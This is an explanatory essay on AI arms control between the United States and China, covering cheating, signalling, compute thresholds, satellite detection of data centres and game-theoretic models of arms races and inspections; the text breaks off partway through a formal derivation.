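# Cheating, signalling and anarchy in AI arms control

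## What are the three problems, and what could an AI agreement limit?

Arms control is any agreement between rivals to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy, or what they do with them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, and most states have joined bans on chemical and biological weapons. Such agreements are still the exception, and rivals often keep building a weapon that both would gain from limiting. Scholars of international relations attribute much of this to three problems: no authority stands above states to enforce a deal, each side can break it in secret, and neither can easily prove its intentions. Governments and researchers now ask whether rivals could agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI), and any such agreement would face the same problems.

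### A bargain about training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare to each other every AI training run above a set size, giving its developer, site and size. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a more ambitious plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under that plan, both countries would declare all their computing capacity, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and confine training to the audited sites. The simpler agreement is enough to show the problems.

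If the United States or China suspected the other of an unreported training run a year after signing, it could not turn to a court backed by police, as a company can when a contract is broken. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries hold a veto there. Theorists use the term *anarchy* for this absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules on them. States under anarchy still trade with each other and keep most of their treaties, so the term does not mean disorder. But the injured party has to enforce an agreement itself, perhaps by resuming its own undeclared runs or by imposing sanctions. Each side also has to provide for its own safety, which gives rise to the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions make the other less safe and both arm.

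*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), argues that a treaty would need little enforcement if leaders on both sides saw the race as a mutual danger, because each would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did. That condition may be hard to meet, since a government that expects to win the race safely has a reason to run it, whatever its rival believes. Even a government that sincerely prefers mutual restraint needs to know whether the other side is holding back, which is why the paper relies on verification to support trust.

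That need to know raises the problem of *cheating*, which means secretly breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it. A state that openly withdraws is not cheating, and it at least gives the other side warning. Under the declaration bargain, a developer could hide a run in two ways, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats as separate problems. The developer could leave a run unreported in a data centre that the other government already knows about. This may look like ordinary business from outside, because the chips that train models also serve customers. Or the developer could use a data centre that nobody has declared.

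Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites would reliably detect such a site if it drew more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss a smaller one. A chip's owner is much easier to find than its location. The paper cites a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably locate more.

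A secret run is dangerous because other governments may discover it too late to respond. A government that learns of the run early can still restart its own programme and keep its position. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. A cheater who stays hidden until the window has closed has little to fear from discovery.

Even if both governments intend to declare every run and have hidden nothing, each still needs a reason to believe the other. A *signal* is an action or statement by which one state tries to inform another about its intentions or abilities. Signing the bargain is a weak signal, because a government that plans to cheat can sign just as easily as an honest one. Theorists call such statements cheap talk and contrast them with costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. Opening a sensitive data centre to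 foreign inspectors might be a costly signal.

Even a proposal to negotiate is a signal, and the other side may distrust it. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to American export controls, according to participants interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security advisor at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". This is an American's account of Chinese motives and deserves some caution, but the suspicion is easy to understand. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and an American offer to limit large training runs could look like another way to pursue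 the same policy.

Solving one of these problems would not solve the others. If each government could see every chip in the other's territory, secret training runs would end, but someone would still have to decide how to respond to a violator that trained openly.

### What arms control means, and what checking it involves

In *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon credits Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin with the most widely used definition of arms control. In a 1961 book, they described the military relation between potential enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies also share interests in avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Cooperating on these interests doesn't require friendship, or even fewer weapons. In *Reciprocal measures for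 arms stabilization* (2005), Schelling presents measures against surprise attack as part of a national military policy, since a state may improve its own position by cooperating with its enemy.

An AI training run fits the idea of arms control a little awkwardly, because a model is not a weapon in the way a missile is. It fits better under the definition given by Robert Bowie, an early writer whom Krepon quotes, which includes agreements to regulate some aspect of the parties' "military capability or potential". A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that can find flaws in an enemy's computer networks is military potential, whatever its developer built it for. Krepon also quotes Donald Brennan, who wanted arms control to remove more danger than the control measures themselves add. That test applies directly to AI, because an inspector who can confirm that a data centre complies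 with the rules may also learn things worth stealing.

States can intervene at different points in a weapon's life. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) places the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the earliest point, since it aims to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions forbid the weapons but not the technology behind them. New START allowed the United States and Russia to have nuclear weapons but capped the numbers, while other agreements govern only what armies do in war. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) also counts tacit restraint as arms control, where two sides hold back without saying so.

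Three activities are easy to confuse when people ask whether an agreement is "verifiable". *Monitoring* is gathering information about what another state is doing. *Verification* is judging from monitoring and other evidence whether that state is complying. *Enforcement* is what other parties do to stop or punish a violation, or to deter one by threatening a response. Taking a satellite photograph of new cooling equipment beside a warehouse is monitoring. Concluding that the warehouse holds undeclared chips and that their use breaks the agreement is verification. Imposing sanctions on the company that owns the warehouse would be enforcement. A government can do well at one of these and fail at the next. For example, the photograph may be clear while the two sides still disagree about what the agreement forbids.

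Monitoring does not always involve visits. For the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, the two superpowers relied on their own intelligence collection, as Lamberth and Scharre note. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI is harder to check, because arms inspectors can take physical measurements that any trained expert can verify, whereas no accepted test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This contrast holds for harm but is much weaker for the chips and electricity used to produce AI systems, which are as physical as missiles. That is the main reason so many proposals limit computing rather than how dangerous a model is.

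### Chips, training runs and weights

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, which a program uses to turn an input into an output. Engineers start with nearly random weights, run huge amounts of text and other data through the model, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. This process takes thousands of specialised chips, which developers house in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling.

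One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations in a training run, and a *compute threshold* is a level of training compute above which a rule applies. FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of the machines that do it. The two are connected by a simple formula:

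time to reach the threshold = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice)

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip achieves 40% of its peak 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and reach the threshold in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. A hundred thousand chips need 29 days, and a thousand need almost eight years. So a threshold in FLOP does not correspond to any particular size of building, and a patient cheater can use a smaller building for longer. The ten-thousand-chip case is worrying because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites stop being reliable at about that size.

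After the large run, which developers call pre-training, they do post-training, further rounds that make the model better at particular tasks such as following instructions or writing software. Then they put the model to use, which engineers call inference. All three stages use the same stock of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that an ideal agreement would restrict dangerous activity at every stage, but it focuses on large pre-training runs because distrustful governments might manage to agree on a limit there and check it. A developer could stay within that limit and still make a model more dangerous through later work.

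Weights also differ from most military hardware in that anyone who holds the file can copy it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A state that steals the file can run as many copies as it has chips for, without the factory it would need to copy a stolen missile. Limits on training therefore have to take effect before the file exists. Afterwards, an agreement can only govern who holds the file and what they do with it.

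### Three kinds of agreement

**Limits on developing powerful models** restrict the training itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets two compute thresholds. Developers may train freely below the lower one, but training between the two without approval, or above the upper one without a special exemption, would be a violation. Post-training has its own upper limit. The treaty's technical body could also order a pause if a model showed worrying behaviour, and a developer who ignored the order would be in breach even if the run was within the compute limits. At the start of December 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI development was in force. Britain aimed to have the G20 sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping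 point* (2026).

**Limits on military uses** prohibit certain applications of AI without restricting the models themselves. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, but they think states could prohibit particular applications. The two most often discussed are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human involvement, and AI in the command of nuclear forces. Violations depend on what the software controls, so a drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may look exactly like one that does not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon that control the use of force and confirm that no AI can command them.

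An agreement on AI in nuclear command must make clear what it bans before anyone can inspect for violations. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Software that launched a missile on its own would clearly breach that agreement. But suppose an AI system only sorts radar data and tells officers that an attack is under way. The officers still decide how to respond, but the system's warning may determine their decision, so the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether they had banned such a system.

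**Notification and warning arrangements** require a state to tell another state something but leave it otherwise free to act. The bargain that opened this section is one example. It allows a run of any size once the government has declared it, and a government violates it by staying silent or reporting falsely. If the two governments added a cap, a declared run above the cap would also break the agreement, but it would be an open breach rather than cheating.

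Warnings about accidents work similarly, but with an extra complication. After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, the United States could not tell whether the Chinese government was hiding an incident or didn't know about it. Triolo adds that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Until they did, failing to report a particular incident would not count as a violation.

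## Why do rivals keep arming when both would gain from restraint?

Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who did most to explain world politics by anarchy, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that each state has to be able to rescue itself because no authority will do it for them. He called this condition self-help. A government that disarms in the hope that its neighbours will do the same risks its survival if they don't. Even governments that want only to keep what they have will arm, because they can't be sure that the others want the same.

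Self-help explains why states own weapons at all, but not why some rivals race while others live side by side for decades with modest forces. Jervis (1978) tried to explain that difference in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

### The security dilemma

A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states can rarely protect themselves without threatening others, a problem known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a threat to its survival. Jervis thinks the British were half right, since Germany did build the fleet with Britain in mind, but they overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

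States can easily reason their way into an arms race without noticing. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have wasted its money but would be no less secure. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side might build.

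Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse, because they take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told a Senate committee that a country which felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience. But leaders can also see the dilemma where there isn't one, as British governments did in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

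According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's forces and take its territory or to protect one's own. The other is whether a state can tell a rival's offensive arms from its defensive ones. Together they give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
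|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case. Even peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first is tempting. | The dilemma exists, but each side can become fairly secure without gravely threatening the other. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can buy defensive arms and will see an aggressor preparing, but aggression may succeed. | The safest case. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms. |

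How a country responds to a rival's weapons depends partly on whether it can tell if they are meant for attack or deterrence. A nuclear missile in a silo can destroy cities in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so the other side can't easily tell which its owner intends. Submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they weren't much use for attacking other submarines. Jervis concluded that two countries relying on them could each build as many as they liked without giving the other a reason to respond.

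AI looks unpromising for restraint because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps a defender repair them and an attacker exploit them, and a rival can't tell from the training run which use the developer intends. It is much less clear whether AI favours offence overall.

States also act on their beliefs about technology, which can be badly wrong. In 1914 most European leaders thought that a quick attack would win the war, so each side feared waiting. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that the technology of the time put European governments in the safest of the four situations, but they behaved as if they were in the most dangerous.

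### Two games

Some rivals arm because they are afraid, and others because they hope to gain. Jervis separates these motives with two simple games.

In the *stag hunt*, which comes from Rousseau, a group of hunters surrounds a stag. They all eat well if everyone stays in position. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather catch the stag, so a hunter leaves only because he fears that someone else will.

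In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free, while the partner receives a heavy sentence. If both inform, they receive moderate sentences, and if both stay silent, they receive light ones. Each suspect's preferred outcome is to inform while the partner stays silent.

The following payoffs apply both games to arms control. They are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the state concerned.

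| Outcome for one state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| It arms and the rival restrains | 3 | 5 |
| Both arm | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains and the rival arms | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a state in the stag hunt thinks its rival will restrain with probability q. Its expected payoffs are:

restrain: 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q

arm: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Restraint makes sense only if 4q is at least 2 + q, which means that q, the chance that the other side will hold back, must be at least 2/3. So two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will still arm if each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will hold back. The required confidence rises as the outcome of restraining alone gets worse. If that outcome is worth −4 rather than 0, q must be at least 6/7, or about 86%. Jervis regards this fear of being exploited as the main force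 behind the security dilemma.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whether its rival restrains (a payoff of 5 rather than 3) or arms (1 rather than 0), so confidence that the rival will restrain doesn't help. Both states therefore arm and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

Analysts disagree about which game describes AI. *The Manhattan Trap* in effect describes a stag hunt, because it argues that racing endangers both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma to people who want their own country to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The paper disputes their view, arguing that they overestimate the prize, underestimate the risks and forget that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, a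 country may gain less from arming against a restrained rival than from mutual restraint, and the problem becomes whether each side can trust the other to hold back.

Governments that fear a catastrophe may be playing *Chicken* rather than a stag hunt. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A government is in this position if it thinks that both sides racing is the worst outcome, but still hopes to win while the other side holds back. Each side then has a reason to look reckless so that the other gives way.

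It is also possible that no deal would benefit both sides, and better inspections wouldn't help governments that prefer to compete. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this situation Deadlock and advises anyone who sees a conflict to consider it before asking why the parties missed a common interest. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, found that the great powers were not seriously open to nuclear arms control, partly because nothing like the Cuban Missile Crisis had recently frightened their leaders.

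### When the game repeats

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, states may restrain themselves if they expect to face each other again. Robert Axelrod made this argument famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the game repeatedly against one another. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last. Oye applies the idea to states, which can likewise match a rival's restraint or its arming.

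The calculation needs Axelrod's letters for the payoffs. T is the temptation to cheat (5), R is the reward for mutual restraint (3) and P is the punishment when both arm (1). It also needs a discount factor, δ, which measures how much a state values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A δ of 0.9 means that 10 points next round are worth 9 today. Suppose a state that cheats will get T once, after which its rival will arm forever:

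value of restraint = R ÷ (1 − δ)

value of cheating = T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

Under permanent retaliation, restraint is at least as good as cheating when δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. A state therefore has no reason to cheat if it cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving and so deters less. With these payoffs, it needs a discount factor of at least 2/3.

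This result assumes that the rival notices the cheating after one round. If it takes L rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes:

δ^L ≥ 0.5

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survives a delay of six rounds (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but not seven (0.48). The delay is measured in rounds rather than years, so the speed of the competition determines how long a violation can stay hidden before restraint breaks down. A delay that hardly mattered for a missile programme could be far too long for AI, where a few months can separate one generation of models from the next. The calculation also assumes that detection is certain once the delay ends, but a real cheater might never be caught.

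Oye adds some practical difficulties. The two sides may disagree about what counts as cheating. A government that retaliates may also find it hard to stop, because arms manufacturers and military planners resist cancelling a programme. A leader in a final term may care little about later rounds.

Another well-known objection is that if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, since there are no later rounds to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye replies that governments don't know when their dealings will end. That is reasonable for trade and most military budgets, but less so if one side expects a breakthrough in AI to settle the competition.

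### A lead that ends the game

Repetition encourages restraint only if one round does not change the payoffs of later rounds. Oye gives an example that breaks this condition, a surprise attack when offence has the advantage. If the attack succeeds, the victim can no longer retaliate, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter it.

A decisive lead in AI would work the same way. Add to the repeated game a probability p that cheating once wins a permanent lead, after which the cheater gets 5 in every round. If the attempt fails, its rival arms forever and it gets 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9:

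restraint: 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30

cheating that wins a permanent lead: 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50

cheating that fails: 5 + 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 14

The expected value of cheating is 50p + 14(1 − p), or 14 + 36p. It exceeds 30, and restraint fails, once p is greater than 16/36, about 0.44. Greater patience can raise this threshold only to 0.5, because a patient state also places a high value on a permanent lead. The value of the lead matters far more. If it is worth 10 points a round instead of 5, restraint fails once p exceeds about 0.2.

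The number p is a belief, since nobody has ever won such a lead and there is no record from which to estimate it. A government can have a reason to arm just because it thinks its rival holds this belief. If American officials doubt that AI can be decisive but think Chinese officials are convinced it can, they should expect China to cheat, which gives them a reason to arm first.

Such arguments influenced the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe almost certain.

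James Fearon, a political scientist, argues for a low p in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He points out that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is too dangerous to invade, whatever the attacker's other advantages. North Korea's nuclear forces, for example, protect it from countries many times richer. AI would have to remove that danger with near certainty, in an operation nobody could rehearse, against a state that could hide its weapons or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. Fearon therefore sees no case for an arms race or for attacks on a rival's AI programme.

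In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) gives AI much more weight. He expects military power to depend on building huge numbers of drones and directing them with AI, and he considers AI arms control unlikely to succeed. But his list of what will determine military power is made "leaving aside nuclear weapons", and Fearon's argument, as applied to the United States and China, rests mostly on those weapons.

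Fearon has the better case on invasion. He is less reassuring about a lead that brings other gains, such as economic dominance or victory in a limited war far from either homeland. Even a sound argument about p prevents a race only if governments accept it. In the same collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller warns that leaders might attack a rival's AI programme because they fear a disarming first strike, even if no such strike is technically possible.

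Fear of losing control of AI may not hold either side back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI, gives one reason. If a disaster would hurt a state equally whether it or its rival caused it, the harm counts equally against moving first and moving second, and cancels out. The state then races as if the danger did not exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. But the harm cancels out only if the rival will go ahead anyway. If both can stop, racing risks a disaster that stopping would prevent, so the harm counts in full. A credible agreement would therefore change the calculation even if nobody's opinion of the danger changed.

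### Can knowing more about a rival make a race worse?

In the games above, each state chooses only between arming and restraint. In another group of models, the race is already under way and the competitors choose how much safety to sacrifice to win it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the simplest model. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e stands for enmity, and disaster is worth 0 to all. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

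With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the equilibrium risk of disaster depends on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the risk is 0.
- If each knows only its own, the risk is 1/3.
- If both know both, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

Information does harm here because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. It can also help, because a leader that sees it has a comfortable margin can be more careful. When teams are less hostile, the benefit can outweigh the harm. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the formulas give a risk of 5/9 when each team knows only its own capability and 5/12 when each also knows the other's. Total ignorance is still the safest condition, but governments that are already running AI programmes can hardly return to it.

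In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption by allowing for luck. A parameter they call decisiveness, m, sets how much a lead counts:

probability that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here k is each state's capability minus its safety, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and more than 99% when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. When luck plays a large part, cutting safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

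In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the model as showing that a wider gap between rivals raises the risk if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are less hostile.

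These results bear on the simple bargain in which the United States and China declare their large training runs. Declarations would show each government how close the other is. In a close race that both consider decisive, knowing this could lead them to cut safety further, particularly if the bargain sets no limit on what they may do next. But the models leave out the main purpose of sharing information in arms control, which is to let each side keep a promise to stop. In a stag hunt, evidence of restraint raises q, and a high enough q makes restraint the better choice. Combining disclosure with a limit seems safest.

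The history of the atomic bomb shows that ignorance of a rival's progress can also do harm. American scientists worked quickly because they feared a German bomb, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the project if he had known that Germany would fail.

### Three disputes about the theory

**Relative gains.** The games so far assume that a state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), objected that states also compare, because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He expressed this with a formula:

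U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state values an outcome at V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its rival's, and k measures how much it minds a gap between them. An agreement gives the state 3 and its rival 5, while no agreement gives each of them 2. A state with k = 0 signs, since 3 is more than 2. A state with k = 1 values the agreement at 3 − (5 − 3) = 1, which is less than 2, so it refuses. A limit on training runs could fail this way if it froze an American lead or gave China time to catch up.

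Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), questioned whether states must care about relative gains to reject unequal agreements. In his model they care only about their own payoffs, but one can later use its gains to attack the other. Unequal agreements fail when the expected losses from war are small enough to make attacking worthwhile, and they can survive when those losses are large. Powell therefore predicts the behaviour that worried Grieco only in the first case. A defender of Grieco can reply that governments rarely know how much they would lose in a war ten years from now, so they watch the gap anyway. For AI, the disagreement leads back to Fearon. If nuclear weapons keep war between great powers ruinous, an unequal AI agreement is easier to accept.

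Suspicion about unequal terms can obstruct a deal even when neither side fears war. Weisiger notes that governments hesitate to appear eager for arms control because the other side may then demand concessions on other issues.

Alexander Wendt argued in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that anarchy, the absence of a world government, doesn't determine whom a state fears. In his view, states learn whom to fear from how others treat them, and self-help is an acquired habit rather than a necessity. Jervis's own historical evidence offers some support, since after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed.

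The usual reply is that friendly intentions may not last. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and that a satisfied state may become dissatisfied. Theorists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Wendt's argument is a good reason not to treat hostility between the United States and China as permanent, but it is less useful to a negotiator who needs an agreement between the two governments as they are now.

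Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that AI competition does not fit the usual scholarly meaning of "arms race", in which rivals' military spending or forces grow unusually fast in response to each other. Spending on military AI was then a small part of defence budgets, and AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Scharre still warned that competition might lead armed forces to field systems before testing them properly, and that automation might speed up combat until people could no longer control it.

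Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a way to answer him by distinguishing races to accumulate existing weapons from races to develop a new technology. In the second kind, the danger comes from developers who neglect safety to finish first. Defence budgets won't reveal this danger, because a private company's training run can contribute to the race without appearing in any military account.

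## When does cheating pay, and why do states refuse the inspections that would catch it?

In the repeated game, a state holds back only if its rival would notice a violation soon enough. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms, because each state decides how much others may see. If two rivals let each other's inspectors watch every factory and base, each would catch any cheating at once, and neither would need to trust the other. Both would also save the money they spend on arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of everything it produced.

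States refuse inspections because monitoring that proves compliance also reveals secrets a rival could exploit. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows the inspectors its defences, which would help anyone planning to attack it. This is known as the *transparency-security trade-off*. Coe and Vaynman use a formal model to work out when this trade-off makes a deal impossible.

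### The temptation to cheat

The model has two states, a builder that might arm and a monitor that wants to prevent it. In every period they divide disputed issues worth 1 in total. The monitor either offers a division or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, air strikes, an invasion or an arms build-up of its own. All of these actions count as conflict, which ends the bargaining. If the builder accepts the offer, it then decides whether to arm secretly during that period.

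| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: how much a payoff next period counts today | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | to be worked out |
| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.2 |
| W | What conflict is worth to the builder once it has armed | 13 |
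| V | What the builder gets if the monitor catches and punishes it | 3 |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together save by avoiding that punishment | 3 |

Coe and Vaynman use only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. With a discount factor of 0.95, a stake worth 1 in every period has a total value of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. If conflict breaks out before the builder has armed, the monitor gets 14, the builder gets 3, and the remaining 3 is destroyed.

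Without a deal, these two states end up in conflict. If the monitor tolerated the builder's arming when λ is 0.1, the builder could expect to gain about 7.1 and the effort would waste about 1.4, leaving 11.5 for the monitor. The monitor gets 14 if it acts before the builder succeeds, so it does.

In a *closed deal*, the builder promises not to arm, the monitor offers it better terms in return, and the monitor checks only with its own spies, satellites and other intelligence. Such a deal can work if and only if:

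δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success multiplied by the gain from being armed rather than punished, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what a cheater expects to lose. The monitor can offer at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, and it withdraws this reward if it detects an attempt or if the attempt succeeds. The model assumes that success becomes public at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining.

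When λ is 0.1, the condition becomes:

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 3 ≥ −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10

0.285 + 2.565τ ≥ 0.75

The monitor therefore needs about an 18% chance of detecting cheating in each period. A builder that kept trying would have about a 38% chance of succeeding before the monitor caught it, which is too low to justify risking the reward. If secret arming is twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the temptation rises from 0.75 to 1.7 and the monitor needs about a 50% chance of detection in each period.

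The value of successful arming matters as much as its speed. If λ stays at 0.2 but successful arming is worth 8 to the builder instead of 13, the required detection falls from 50% to about 8%. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, under which a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power much more. More destructive conflict also lowers the required detection, because both sides gain more by avoiding it. If conflict were worth 12 to the monitor instead of 14, the surplus would be 5 and detection of about 20% would be enough.

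The model's first corollary is that a closed deal is possible if and only if the monitor's own intelligence is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Warships should be easier to limit through a closed deal than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a shipyard can't disguise a battleship as a merchant vessel.

In the example only one state can arm. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each arm and monitor the other, so the surplus has to reward both. Suppose each faces the builder's temptation and the surplus is still 3. When λ is 0.1, each must have about a 47% chance of detecting the other's cheating, compared with 18% before. When λ is 0.2, even certain detection is not enough. A surplus of 6 would restore both earlier thresholds. A mutual arms race may well be wasteful enough to create a surplus that large, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

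### How inspections can destroy a deal

If the monitor's own intelligence falls short, the two sides can make an *open deal*, in which the builder admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports its activities. The second corollary is that if inspectors learn only whether the builder is arming, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring never needs to be perfect.

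This result depends on the monitor reacting quickly. Coe and Vaynman assume that periods are short, so the builder can't achieve much in one. In the example, even certain detection no longer deters the builder once λ exceeds about 0.32, because a single period's head start is then worth more than the monitor can offer for compliance. If a state can build a weapon faster than its rival can respond, inspections alone won't produce a deal.

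Real inspectors also learn other things. Let M be what conflict is worth to the monitor when it can use what its inspectors have seen, and N what conflict is worth to the builder in that situation. Inspections can raise M above 14 and push N below 3. An open deal then has to meet two conditions:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](20 − M − N) ≥ −k + δλ(W − N)

1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 20

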